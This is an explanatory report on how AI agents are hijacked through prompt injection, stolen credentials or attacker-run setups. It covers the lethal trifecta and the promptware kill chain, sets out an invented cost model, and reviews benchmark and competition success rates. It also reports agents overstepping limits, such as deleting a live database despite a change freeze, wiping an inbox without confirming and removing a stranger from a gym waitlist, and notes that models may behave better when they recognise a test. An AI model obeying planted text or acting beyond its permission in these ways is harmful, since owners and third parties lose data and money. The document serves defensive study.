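# Hijacked and Misdirected AI Agents: How Attackers Use Them and Why the Harm Can Exceed the Loss of a Machine

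## What it means to hijack or direct an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that plans and uses tools to carry out many steps with little supervision. People use agents to write software, sort email, keep calendars and handle purchasing. To do this, an agent needs access to the files and accounts of its owner, the person or organisation it should be working for. Anyone who gains control of the agent can use that access too. Hijacking means making someone else's agent pursue the attacker's aim, usually through text the agent reads while doing its task. Attackers can also take control of an agent with a stolen password or key, or set up their own agents.

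The harm can extend beyond the computer that runs the agent. If an attacker wipes a server, its owner loses time and has to repair it. An agent controlled by an attacker may forward private letters, pay false invoices or change another company's records, and some of the people harmed will never have used an agent.

### The agent loop

The model inside an agent only produces text, so other software has to turn that text into action. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency NIST, therefore defines an agent as one or more generative models plus scaffolding, the surrounding software that lets a model use tools.

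*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the software and the model work together in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software adds the user's request to a set of standing instructions and sends the whole text, called the prompt, to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as one that runs a command or searches the web. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer. A single instruction from the user can set off hundreds of tool calls.

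Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the manual for a rival programming agent, gives the example of a programmer who asks the agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the error messages, searches for the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again. The programmer chose none of those steps and may not have approved each one. In recent versions of Claude Code, the usual starting mode does not ask a person about most actions. A classifier, a separate automatic check, reviews them in the background and blocks the ones it rates as risky.

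Everything the agent reads while it works goes into the same text as the owner's request, including error messages, web pages and emails from strangers.

### Credentials

A mail service or a bank requires a program to present a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves it has permission, before acting on its requests. The owner typically grants this permission when connecting the agent to the account, by approving access on a consent screen, and a token is issued for certain kinds of action. The agent's software then attaches the token to its requests, and the service carries them out in the owner's name.

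In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues (2025) distinguished two things that a service ought to establish: which agent is calling, and which person has delegated which permissions to it. They point out that agents' actions often cannot be distinguished from their users' actions, which makes it hard to determine later who did what. Even with a perfect record of identity, a token that proves the agent may send mail doesn't show whether the owner wanted a particular message or whether a stranger's text prompted it.

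Owners have a practical reason to give agents a lot of access. In *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Purdue University and the AI company Perplexity, observe that a useful agent often needs to open files, query databases, run code and make transactions. OpenClaw, a free assistant that people run on their own computers, is an extreme case. According to Krebs on Security (2026), it is most useful with complete access to its user's digital life.

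*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends limiting an agent's credentials to a defined scope and time, and preventing the agent from passing them on. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system called MiniScope in which an intermediary holds the reusable credentials and the agent never sees them. An attacker who hijacks such an agent has less to steal, but can still use it to request anything from the intermediary that the current session allows.

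### Instructions and data

Much of computer security depends on keeping instructions separate from data. For example, a website may ask for a visitor's name and insert the answer into a command in SQL, the language that databases use. If the website is carelessly programmed, a visitor can type text that the database runs as a command, an attack known as SQL injection. Programmers prevent this by defining the command first and passing the visitor's text separately, so that the database engine can never interpret the text as a command.

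Language models have no equivalent of that fix. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which doesn't publish staff surnames, explained why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In his example, a recruiter's software instructs a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, then gives it the text of each CV. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's line as one run of text, and it may follow either. He writes that a model doesn't distinguish between data and instructions and only ever predicts the next token, a small piece of text.

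Prompt injection is text that an agent receives as content but follows as an instruction. The term dates from 2022, when the attacker was usually the person typing to the model. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) then showed that outsiders could plant text in material the model would later retrieve, and named this indirect prompt injection.

Developers label the parts of a prompt. In Codex, every item has a role, such as "developer" or "user", and Bolin explains that the role indicates how much weight the content should have. The role guides the model, but nothing outside the model enforces it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models identify the source of text by its label. They trained simple classifiers to detect the label from a model's internal activity, using passages that were identical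 except for their labels. They then gave the model text that sounded like one source but was labeled as another. The classifiers mostly identified the source that the text sounded like.

The same measurements predicted how attacks would turn out. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was 2% where the model showed least confusion about the source and 70% where it showed most. A model without an enforced boundary can still ignore planted text most of the time, and training can help it do so more often, but it lacks the guarantee that a well-built database gives. David C thinks there is a good chance that models will never have that guarantee, and advises designers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a trusted helper that outsiders can talk into misusing its privileges.

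### Three routes to control

A hijacked agent belongs to the victim and keeps using its own credentials, so the attacker doesn't need a password. The attacker only needs to write somewhere the agent will read, such as a web page, an incoming email or a calendar entry. NIST therefore classifies agent hijacking as a type of indirect prompt injection.

The owner is in the best position to notice an attack, but the usual records may not help much. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with wide access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. This triggers no alert because the logs show a trusted agent acting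 within its permissions. David C is a little more hopeful about detection, because attackers will probably need several tries to get an injection right, and an owner who monitors the agent can spot the failed tool calls. Without such monitoring, the first person to notice may be a third party harmed by the attack, such as a supplier whose payment went elsewhere.

Stolen access also involves a victim's agent, but the attacker doesn't have to deceive the model. The attacker obtains a login, key or token, or finds the agent's control panel open to the internet. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that keys are easiest to steal when organisations never change them, share them among several agents or store them badly. An attacker with a working token may be able to call the mail service directly, bypassing the model and any training it has had to refuse harmful requests. Li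 and colleagues cite a flaw in one agent program that allowed this kind of attack without involving the language model.

An attacker who gets into an agent's control panel can also change what the owner sees. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester whose work Krebs on Security reported, found that misconfigured OpenClaw panels let an outsider read every credential the agent used. The outsider could then copy data out through the agent's existing connections, disguised as normal traffic, and filter or rewrite messages before the owner saw them. The owner would therefore be among the last to find out. The services the agent connects to have a better chance of noticing if they tie each credential to the environment where it belongs, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends, because a stolen token then fails elsewhere.

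An attacker-run agent has no unwitting owner, because the attacker sets it up and instructs it, using a model that is paid for, stolen or free to download. It starts with only the attacker's own access and has to gain the rest by ordinary means, such as exploiting weak passwords. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reported in May that attackers already use models in their operations to automate reconnaissance and develop tools. A company that hosts the model may notice, since the requests pass through its servers, but no company sees them if the attacker runs a downloaded model on their own hardware. The targets and whoever guards their networks can observe the intrusion, but they may find no clear sign that an agent was behind it. Some authorities treat this as a separate subject, including NIST, which expressly excluded the misuse of agents for cyberattacks when it asked for evidence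 on agent security.

One route can lead to another. A hijacked agent may give the attacker its keys, which the attacker can then use without the agent. Krebs on Security reported that an attack in early 2026 began with text planted for a coding assistant's automated workflow and ended with an unauthorised second agent on thousands of machines.

### Attacks and accidents

Agents also do damage when no attacker is directing them. Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, wrote in a post quoted by Krebs on Security that her OpenClaw agent began deleting her inbox in bulk even though she had told it to confirm before acting. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that is told to keep a system running as long as possible and might switch off security updates to avoid restarts. Li and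 colleagues add more ordinary causes, such as a recovery routine that repeats an action already taken.

An event is an attack if a person chose its aim. Attacks and accidents can be hard to tell apart at the time, since a deleted inbox looks much the same either way, but the distinction matters for weighing evidence. An accident shows what an agent's permissions allow, but not how often attackers succeed or what they would do with the same permissions. A thief with access to a mailbox, for example, would have a use for the bank details in it, unlike an agent that damages the mailbox by accident.

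### Machine damage and reach

Machine damage means the loss, wiping or disabling of the computer an agent runs on, plus the downtime and the cost of restoring it. It excludes misuse of data or accounts. Reach means everything an agent's permissions and credentials allow it to read, change, spend or send.

An agent's reach has little to do with the price of the machine it runs on. An agent on a cheap laptop may have credentials for a company's payment system, while one on an expensive server may be confined to a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files, programs and networks it can touch. Damage inside the machine is also often easier to repair than damage outside it. Claude Code copies each file before editing it so the user can restore the old version, but Anthropic warns that this does not work for actions on remote systems such as databases. Similarly, no one can undo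 the disclosure of a confidential document once a stranger has read it.

Losing a machine can still be worse than losing control of an agent, because some computers hold the only copy of valuable work or run a service that many people depend on, and some agents can access almost nothing. The same attack can also cause both losses, since an agent with permission to delete files can wreck its own machine. When the attacker runs the agent, the machine is the attacker's too, and losing it would not harm the victims. For agents that belong to somebody else, the question is whether, and under what conditions, an attacker's use of the agent's access harms the owner and third parties more than damage to the machine would.

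## The argument that a hijacked agent costs more than a lost machine

### The spare machine

Some people who use coding agents deal with the risk of hijacking by running the agent on a computer they don't care about. A used laptop or a small rented server costs little, and if a mistake or an attack wrecks it, they can wipe it and start again.

In online discussions in early 2026, the more careful people gave this advice on the condition that the owner control exactly what personal information goes onto the machine. They expected an agent with free rein to trash its system at some point, and someone to misuse whatever information was on it, perhaps by putting it on the public internet. Other users replied that the machine was never the main problem. A personal assistant is only as useful as the data and tools its owner connects to it, and anyone who controls a connected mailbox can use it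 to recover the passwords of other accounts.

A spare machine does help, more because it limits what an agent can reach than because of its price. The software engineer Sophie Alpert pointed out in *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop* (2025) that desktop operating systems offer no good way to give an agent access to everything on a computer except the password manager, the bank and the keys stored in files. People who run an agent on their everyday laptop can't say with confidence what it can reach. On an empty machine, the agent can reach almost nothing at first, and the owner adds access one account at a time.

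Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) gives both halves of this advice. It recommends running the agent on a separate computer or virtual machine that the owner treats as disposable and rebuilds regularly. It also recommends creating accounts and keys solely for the agent and giving it only non-sensitive data. The need for these further precautions suggests that a disposable computer isn't enough on its own.

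Fisher, in *--dangerously-skip-permissions is the only safe mode*, also locates the risk in the credentials an agent can reach. He imagines two programmers: Bob approves each of his agent's actions, and Alice lets hers act without asking. Fisher worries more about Bob, because Bob's caution suggests that his machine holds credentials he doesn't trust the agent with, and one day he will approve something he shouldn't. The story assumes that Alice has already put such credentials out of her agent's reach. The software doesn't force her to do this, and if she hasn't, she is in more danger than Bob.

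### The confused deputy

Long before language models existed, programs did harm using permissions they legitimately held. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. To collect statistics on its use, the company allowed the compiler to write files in the directory where it was stored. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output.

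One customer gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the file because the compiler had permission to write there. Tymshare lost its billing information, although its computer was undamaged.

The customer had no permission to write to the billing file, but could ask the compiler, which did have permission, to write to it. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it. The compiler had no way to specify which authority it was using for which file. His remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. Customers would give the compiler a capability for their own output file, but they could not give it one for the billing file because they had none.

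An owner's agent has the same weakness in a worse form, because a model receives everything as one text. Tymshare's compiler received the customer's file name separately from the company's instructions, so a programmer could repair it. When a model's output controls tools, David C advises designers to estimate the impact by imagining the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools.

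This is an upper limit, because in practice the model may ignore the planted text or fail at the task, and the attacker then gets less than direct access would have given. The limit depends on the agent's tools and hardly at all on the computer it runs on. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further and write that an agent's privileges directly determine the level of risk. That is too strong if risk includes the likelihood of a hijacking, because an agent with wide privileges that never reads anything from outsiders is much harder to hijack.

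### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, made exposure to outsiders part of the test. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, listed three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

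An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent can access private data, reads untrusted content where the attacker can plant an instruction, and has an outgoing channel for sending the data to the attacker.

The combination is easy to assemble by accident, since a single tool can supply all of it. An agent connected to a mailbox can read messages from strangers, see private letters and usually send mail. Willison's other example is a connector to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It let an agent read reports that anyone could file, open private projects and publish changes. He found that vendors had promptly fixed almost all the cases he collected, usually by closing the outgoing channel. They can't do that for owners who combine tools from several makers, because no vendor is responsible for the combination.

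An agent moved to another computer keeps all three capabilities if the owner connects the same accounts. Even strict isolation may not be enough. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes a flaw in Cowork, an agent for office work that ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. Outsiders reported that a malicious file in the user's working folder could cause the agent to send other files from that folder to an attacker's account. The files got out even though the virtual machine stayed isolated and the user's computer was undamaged. Anthropic has since blocked that route.

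Willison's test covers only data theft. An agent that pays invoices can pay a fake one without access to private data, and an agent with permission to delete records can delete them without an outgoing channel. An owner who removes one of the three capabilities protects private data but still has to consider what the agent could spend or destroy.

### What a capable agent adds

A thief with a stolen password still has to find his way around an unfamiliar company's files, work out which system pays suppliers, and write the messages or code he needs, whereas a hijacked agent already does such work for its owner. Anthropic writes that agents are becoming able to do work that once took a person or a team, and that its own developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, an idea the company would have rejected out of hand a year earlier. It says better training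 and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, but the damage one failure could do keeps growing with the agents' abilities and access. In April 2026 it judged the potential damage from one model, Claude Mythos Preview, too great to release it.

Agents also work fast. The Australian Signals Directorate describes systems that adapt to results and create subagents to divide complex work. It warns separately that attackers' use of AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its exploitation. Speed matters to the owner of a hijacked agent because detection usually depends on somebody reading a log or noticing an odd message, and the agent can finish a long series of actions before anyone does.

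The hijacking may also outlast the session in which it began. Replacing the computer, which would fix damage to the machine, may not end the hijacking. Agents keep memories, saved instructions and scheduled tasks, and Microsoft warns that an attacker who alters these can steer the agent's later behaviour. If the attacker has used the agent to give an outside program access to a mail service, the mail service keeps that permission after the owner wipes the machine. An owner who restores the agent's memory from a backup may also restore an instruction the attacker planted there.

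Finally, a hijacking can spread from one agent to others that fully trust it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical company whose agent sorts customer support requests. An attacker compromises a scheduling component that the agent uses, then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Microsoft similarly notes that a single malicious post on Moltbook, a platform where agents read one another's posts, can reach many agents, though it says the practical danger is confined to those with a lot of authority and weak checks.

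Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, arranged these possibilities into a sequence. Security specialists use "kill chain" for the stages of an attack, any of which a defender may be able to interrupt. "Promptware" is the researchers' word for text that works like malicious software when a model reads it. Their chain has seven stages:

1. Initial access: the attacker's text reaches the model.
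2. Privilege escalation: the model does things that its training or instructions would normally prevent.
3. Reconnaissance: the attack uses the model to discover what data, tools and services are available.
4. Persistence: the attacker's text stays in the agent's memory or in material it will read again.
5. Command and control: the attacker gives new orders while the attack is under way.
6. Lateral movement: the attack passes to other users, devices or programs.
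7. Actions on objective: the attacker gets the data, money or other result that was the aim.

Attackers can skip or merge stages. The researchers examined 36 prominent studies and real incidents and found that attacks had grown from three stages to five over about three years. In their abstract, they count at least 21 attacks that passed through four or more stages, but in their introduction they count at least 15. Either count shows that long attacks are possible, but not how common they are, because the researchers chose well-known cases and mixed laboratory demonstrations with attacks on real victims.

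The examples also show that a hijacker doesn't always get the full use of a skilled worker. Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026), in an essay also called *The Promptware Kill Chain*, describe two demonstrations in detail. In one, the attacker used a calendar invitation to make the victim's assistant stream video of the victim. In the other, an email assistant put private information into messages that infected the recipients' assistants. Neither demonstration included reconnaissance or command and control. Without those stages, an attacker has to guess beforehand what the agent can reach and can't correct the agent when something goes wrong, so he can't use much of its skill.

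### Three kinds of loss

Comparing a hijacking with a wrecked computer is easier if we separate losses to the machine, to the owner's data and accounts, and to third parties.

An owner can estimate in advance the most that losing a machine would cost, because replacement, restoration and downtime all have a price. Good backups lower the cost of restoration and downtime. The loss can exceed that limit if the machine has the only copy of something valuable, but the owner can avoid this by making another copy.

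The more data and accounts an agent can access, the more its user can lose if it is hijacked. A connected mailbox exposes the emails in it, and a connected card exposes the money it can spend. Some of these losses are limited too, since a card has a credit limit and the bank may refund fraudulent purchases. The harm from disclosing a medical letter or a client's contract is hard to measure in money, and it cannot be refunded.

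Third-party losses depend on how many people an attacker can reach through the agent's permissions, not on the cost of the computer that runs it. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an account from the grith.ai blog of the early 2026 attack on Cline, a programming tool. The attacker hijacked an agent that sorted incoming reports for Cline's makers, and so obtained the key for publishing new versions. For eight hours, everyone who installed or updated Cline also received OpenClaw, a second agent they hadn't authorised. There were about 4,000 downloads, but the number of people harmed may be lower, because one person can download a program several times and an unwanted installation doesn't always lead to theft.

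An AI agent can harm third parties even when nobody has attacked it. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate commented on an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its owner. The assistant booked further ahead than the gym allowed, removed another customer from a waiting list, and could not undo the removal. The harm was small and fell entirely on a stranger, while the owner's computer worked normally.

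Who bears the loss affects the owner's choices. An owner deciding whether to connect a publishing key to an agent will naturally think about the trouble a theft would cause them, and may think less about the people who use the software. If the owner later compensates those users, the loss moves from the users to the owner and should be counted only once in the total.

### A worked example

Suppose someone runs an agent on a spare computer, as advised, but gives it a mailbox, a payment card and a key for publishing a small piece of software. All figures below are invented to illustrate the comparison.

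| What is lost | Who bears it | Invented cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Computer: 300 to replace, 200 to restore, 100 in downtime | Owner | 600 |
| Mailbox: securing other accounts and dealing with disclosed letters | Owner | 1,500 |
| Payment card: purchases the bank does not refund | Owner | 1,000 |
| Publishing key: withdrawing a tampered version and replacing the key | Owner | 3,000 |
| Publishing key: 500 users each spend 40 dollars' worth of time cleaning up | Third parties | 20,000 |

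A hijacking that exploits all three connections costs the owner 5,500 dollars and costs everyone together 25,500. Wrecking the computer costs 600.

The size of a loss is only half of the comparison, because machines may fail much more often than attackers succeed. Let p be the probability of a hijacking in a year, L its average cost and C the cost of machine damage. Suppose machine damage is k times as likely as hijacking, so that its probability is k × p. The expected yearly cost of each is its probability multiplied by its cost:

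- machine damage: k × p × C
- hijacking: p × L

Since p appears in both, it cancels out, and hijacking has the larger expected cost whenever L is greater than k × C. In the example, the owner's losses are about 9 times the cost of the machine, so hijacking is the larger expected loss for the owner if machine damage is less than about 9 times as likely as hijacking. Counting everyone's losses, which total 42.5 times the cost of the machine, raises that limit to 42.5 times as likely.

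When k is between those two numbers, the owner and the public have different priorities. Suppose the yearly chance of hijacking is 1% and the chance of machine damage is 20%, so k is 20. Machine damage then costs an expected 120 dollars a year. Hijacking costs the owner an expected 55 dollars a year and costs everyone, including the owner, 255 dollars in total. An owner who considers only their own losses would sensibly worry more about machine damage, although hijacking does more harm overall.

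If the spare machine costs 50 dollars instead of 300, C falls to 350 dollars and the expected cost of machine damage falls with it, but L does not change. Removing the publishing key cuts the cost of a hijacking from 25,500 dollars to 2,500, which is only about four times the cost of losing the original machine.

L has to be an average over all hijackings. David C's rule yields a worst case, which suits a designer deciding what to allow but overstates the expected loss. Suppose every hijacker exploits the mailbox and the card but only one in ten uses the publishing key. The average cost to everyone is then 4,800 dollars, or 8 times the cost of the machine, and with k at 20, machine damage becomes the larger expected loss. But a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can have the same average yearly cost, and a small firm that could replace a dozen laptops might not survive one large fraud.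 Such a firm has reason to give hijacking more weight than the formula does.

### Where the argument fails

Some agents can reach almost nothing. When Claude runs code in Anthropic's chat service, it uses a temporary container on the company's servers and has no access to the user's own files. Anthropic describes the potential damage as minimal but says this setup also limits what Claude can do. Some programmers do something similar at home by giving the agent a copy of their code and no credentials, then checking its work and publishing it themselves from another machine. L is close to zero for an agent with no credentials and no network connection, so machine damage will usually be the greater loss, even if both are small. The protection weakens if the owner runs the agent's work unchecked on a computer with more access.

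The comparison also changes if the machine controls industrial equipment, because C may then be enormous. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners report that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence. If a factory loses 50,000 dollars an hour, to invent another figure, and stops for ten hours, it loses half a million dollars, however cheap the failed computer was. With k at 20, a hijacking would have to cost more than 10 million dollars to have the larger expected cost. A failure might also injure people, which the cost of replacement and downtime doesn't include. But whoever hijacks such an agent can perhaps operate the equipment as well as stop it, so L may be very large too. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, which would rule out this use.

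The most serious challenge to the argument is how often the harm is accidental. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected public reports of incidents in which an agent's own action caused harm or served an attacker. In 72 of the incidents it kept, someone suffered real harm outside a test or demonstration. Of those 72, 62 involved no attacker and 2 were prompt injections. AI models assigned these labels, but when another model relabelled the 72 incidents, its labels matched in 66 cases on whether there had been an attacker, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain the majority without one. By contrast, of 89 attacks that researchers had shown to work on real products, 76 were prompt injections.

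*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) has a more even balance. It contains 487 records going back to 2022. Among those with real harm, 92 were attacks or other events seen in the wild and 87 were failures without an adversary. For cases where the system was built on a generative model and the agent itself acted, the figures are 44 and 34. The registry differs from the other catalogue partly because it includes earlier years and cases in which an AI system was the target and took no action.

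Neither catalogue can be used to estimate k, because both depend on what people chose to publish and nobody knows how many agents were running without incident. Kumar and colleagues warn against treating their counts as rates. They also give each event one record regardless of its size, so a campaign against thousands of people counts the same as the deletion of one person's folder.

Few of the accidents resemble a broken computer. Data loss was the most common harm in the 72 incidents that Wang and colleagues examined. It occurred in 32 of them, often through the agent's access to something outside its own machine. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of the business SaaStr, although the user had ordered a freeze on changes. Wang and colleagues recreated the situation offline. In their version, the project's tests used the same database as the live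 site, so an agent that ran the tests to check its work wiped the live site's records. Current models did this in about half of the runs. No records disappeared in 15 runs where the tests used a temporary database instead. Running the agent on a spare laptop would not have protected SaaStr, because an agent with the same database password would have deleted the same records. A spare laptop would have helped in other cases, such as one in which an agent deleted its user's photos.

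Accidents like SaaStr's therefore need their own term, because k should count only damage to the machine. If q is the yearly probability of an accident through the agent's accounts and A is its average cost, the expected cost of the agent's reach is p × L plus q × A. This is the sum to compare with machine damage. If accidents are frequent, q × A may exceed p × L, which would make hijacking the smaller part of the risk from an agent's credentials. Accidents also give the owner more reason to limit those credentials than the threat of hijacking does alone.

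## Experiments on hijacking agents

The probability of a hijacking depends on how often attackers try and how often an attempt works. To measure how often an attempt works, researchers plant instructions where an agent will read them and count how often it follows them. Experiments can't measure how often real attackers try, because that depends on what attackers find worth their time.

### How a hijacking test works

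New studies still build on AgentDojo, a test platform from 2024. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes it as a simulation of an office with email and a calendar, a bank, a travel service and a team chat. The agent receives a legitimate task, such as finding out who else is coming to a networking event. To answer, it has to open a calendar entry in which the experimenters have planted text. The experimenters also choose the attacker's goal, which in this case is to make the agent send an email that the user never asked for.

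When the agent stops, a program inspects the simulated accounts and counts the attack as successful only if the email was sent. If the agent agrees to send it but makes a mistake, the attack has failed. This check is more reliable than asking a second model to judge the conversation. AgentDojo also gives the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary request to confirm that it can do it, because an agent that couldn't carry out the attack would otherwise look secure. Experimenters also record how many legitimate tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking it, because an agent that does nothing can't be hijacked but is useless.

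The early results are now dated. InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases from 2024, found that an agent built on GPT-4 followed the planted instruction 24% of the time. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute ran AgentDojo on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack worked in 11% of attempts, while the best of the institute's new attacks worked in 81% against the same model. A low attack success rate may therefore mean only that the testers used old attacks.

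Hofer and colleagues updated this work in June 2026 with automatically generated attacks. They used 80 test cases, each pairing a legitimate task with an attacker's aim, on two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, and on OpenAI's GPT-5. The better of their two methods hijacked Qwen3-4B in 45.2% of attempts and GPT-5 in about 5%. Planted text that worked on the small models did not work on GPT-5. The researchers regard this as a real barrier for attackers who can't query their target model. Anyone could pay to query GPT-5, though, so the barrier mainly protects agents whose model is private or unknown.

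The attacker did not have to guess what the owner would ask for, because text prepared for a whole range of tasks worked at least as well as text prepared for one particular task. But the researchers assumed that the attacker knew exactly how the agent was built, including its tools and standing instructions. This assumption is realistic for a free program such as OpenClaw and less so for an agent that a company has built for its own staff.

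### One success over many attempts

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to success rates of 0.5% and 8.5%, the lowest and highest among the models in a 2026 competition described below.

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
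|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At 0.5%, an attacker needs 139 attempts for a better than even chance.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, with each having the same chance of success whatever happened in the others. When this isn't true, the formula can overestimate or underestimate the attacker's chance. Suppose an attack always succeeds during one of an agent's 200 tasks and never during the other 199. Its average success rate is 0.5%, but an attacker who picks one task at random and tries 100 times on that task still has only a 0.5% chance. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts.

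In the US institute's test, the average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% over 25 attempts. The formula predicts near certainty, so the agent must have resisted some aims consistently. Hofer and colleagues report a larger rise than the formula predicts, with GPT-5's rate going from about 5% to 30% over four attempts, compared with a predicted 19%. Four attempts at exactly 5% can't yield more than 20%, even if no two successes fall on the same task, so either the 5% is a loose approximation or attempts were counted differently for the two figures.

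Suppose an attacker sends the same text to many people, and 10,000 agents read it. If each agent has a 0.5% chance of obeying, the expected number of hijacked agents is 50, whether or not the attacks succeed independently. A success rate low enough to reassure one owner can therefore still make a mass attack worthwhile.

### Competitions and developers' own figures

People are often better than software at finding new attacks, so AI companies and government institutes support public competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4%, succeeded.

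The organisers also reran a selected subset of the attacks. With a single query, models broke the rules for 20% to 60% of the behaviours in the subset, and with ten queries most models approached 100%. The 3.4% figure is much lower because it includes all the participants' ineffective attacks, while the second test measured what happens once somebody has found effective ones. An attacker who can copy a successful attack has a chance of success closer to that in the second test.

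A later competition focused on indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, across 41 scenarios in which agents called tools, wrote code or operated a computer. The organisers evaluated whether an agent took the harmful action and whether its final reply gave the user any sign of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, about 3.2% of attempts. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models have successors, so these rates are better evidence of how much developers' models differed at the time than of how vulnerable current agents are.

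Anthropic has since published lower rates in its system cards, the documents that developers release about a new model's abilities and risks. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company. Across 19 scenarios, a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with roughly 18% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The rate stayed near zero at 100 attempts, though it would have risen to about 10% if each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest result yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection.

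The same June card covers attacks that adapt to a coding agent's responses. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, quotes a success rate of 0.41% for the new model and 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. The risk these rates imply depends heavily on what they count. If 0.41% of attempts succeed, the chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts is 56%. If 0.41% is instead the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, all 200 attempts failed in almost every scenario.

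OpenAI's models have also improved, but they still find indirect attacks harder to resist than direct ones. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the attack came through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content. In September 2026, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra, the successor model, as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

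Benchmarks become less useful as developers learn from them. The organisers of the 2026 competition give each developer the attacks that worked on its models. This helps the developer fix the weaknesses but makes the old attacks a weaker test of the next model, so the organisers plan to hold new rounds each quarter. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures in the alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and the same is true of hijacking tests.

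A model's score also leaves out safeguards that a finished product adds, such as approval boxes and separate classifiers, unless the testers switch them on. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a three-week Gray Swan competition with large prizes for prompt injections against production agent harnesses, the software that developers ship around their models. The competition's results should be more useful to owners than another score for a model on its own.

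### Attacks on commercial agents

Researchers have also attacked products directly. These tests show what a hijacker can get from a product, but rarely how often such attacks succeed. In February 2025, Li, Zhou and colleagues, in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, tested Computer Use, an early Anthropic agent that operated a web browser. They controlled posts on Reddit and a website of their own, and gave the agent a user's address, card number and email login.

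The agent disclosed the card number and address in all 10 trials in which it came across a malicious post. In another 10 trials, it downloaded and ran an unknown file, a stand-in for malware, every time. In the last 10, it sent emails from the user's account asking a parent for money or card details. These success rates are still quite uncertain, because a true rate of 74% would produce ten successes out of ten about one time in 20. When the researchers sent the agent straight to the malicious website, instead of having it come across a post first, it disclosed nothing in 10 trials.

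The three outcomes differ in who would bear the loss. A stolen card number would cost the owner or the bank money, the unknown file would threaten the machine first, and the emails would harm the parents. The researchers did not save the data that the agent submitted, and they did not study whether a parent would have paid. The experiment therefore caused no actual loss, and its 10-out-of-10 result can't be converted into a dollar amount.

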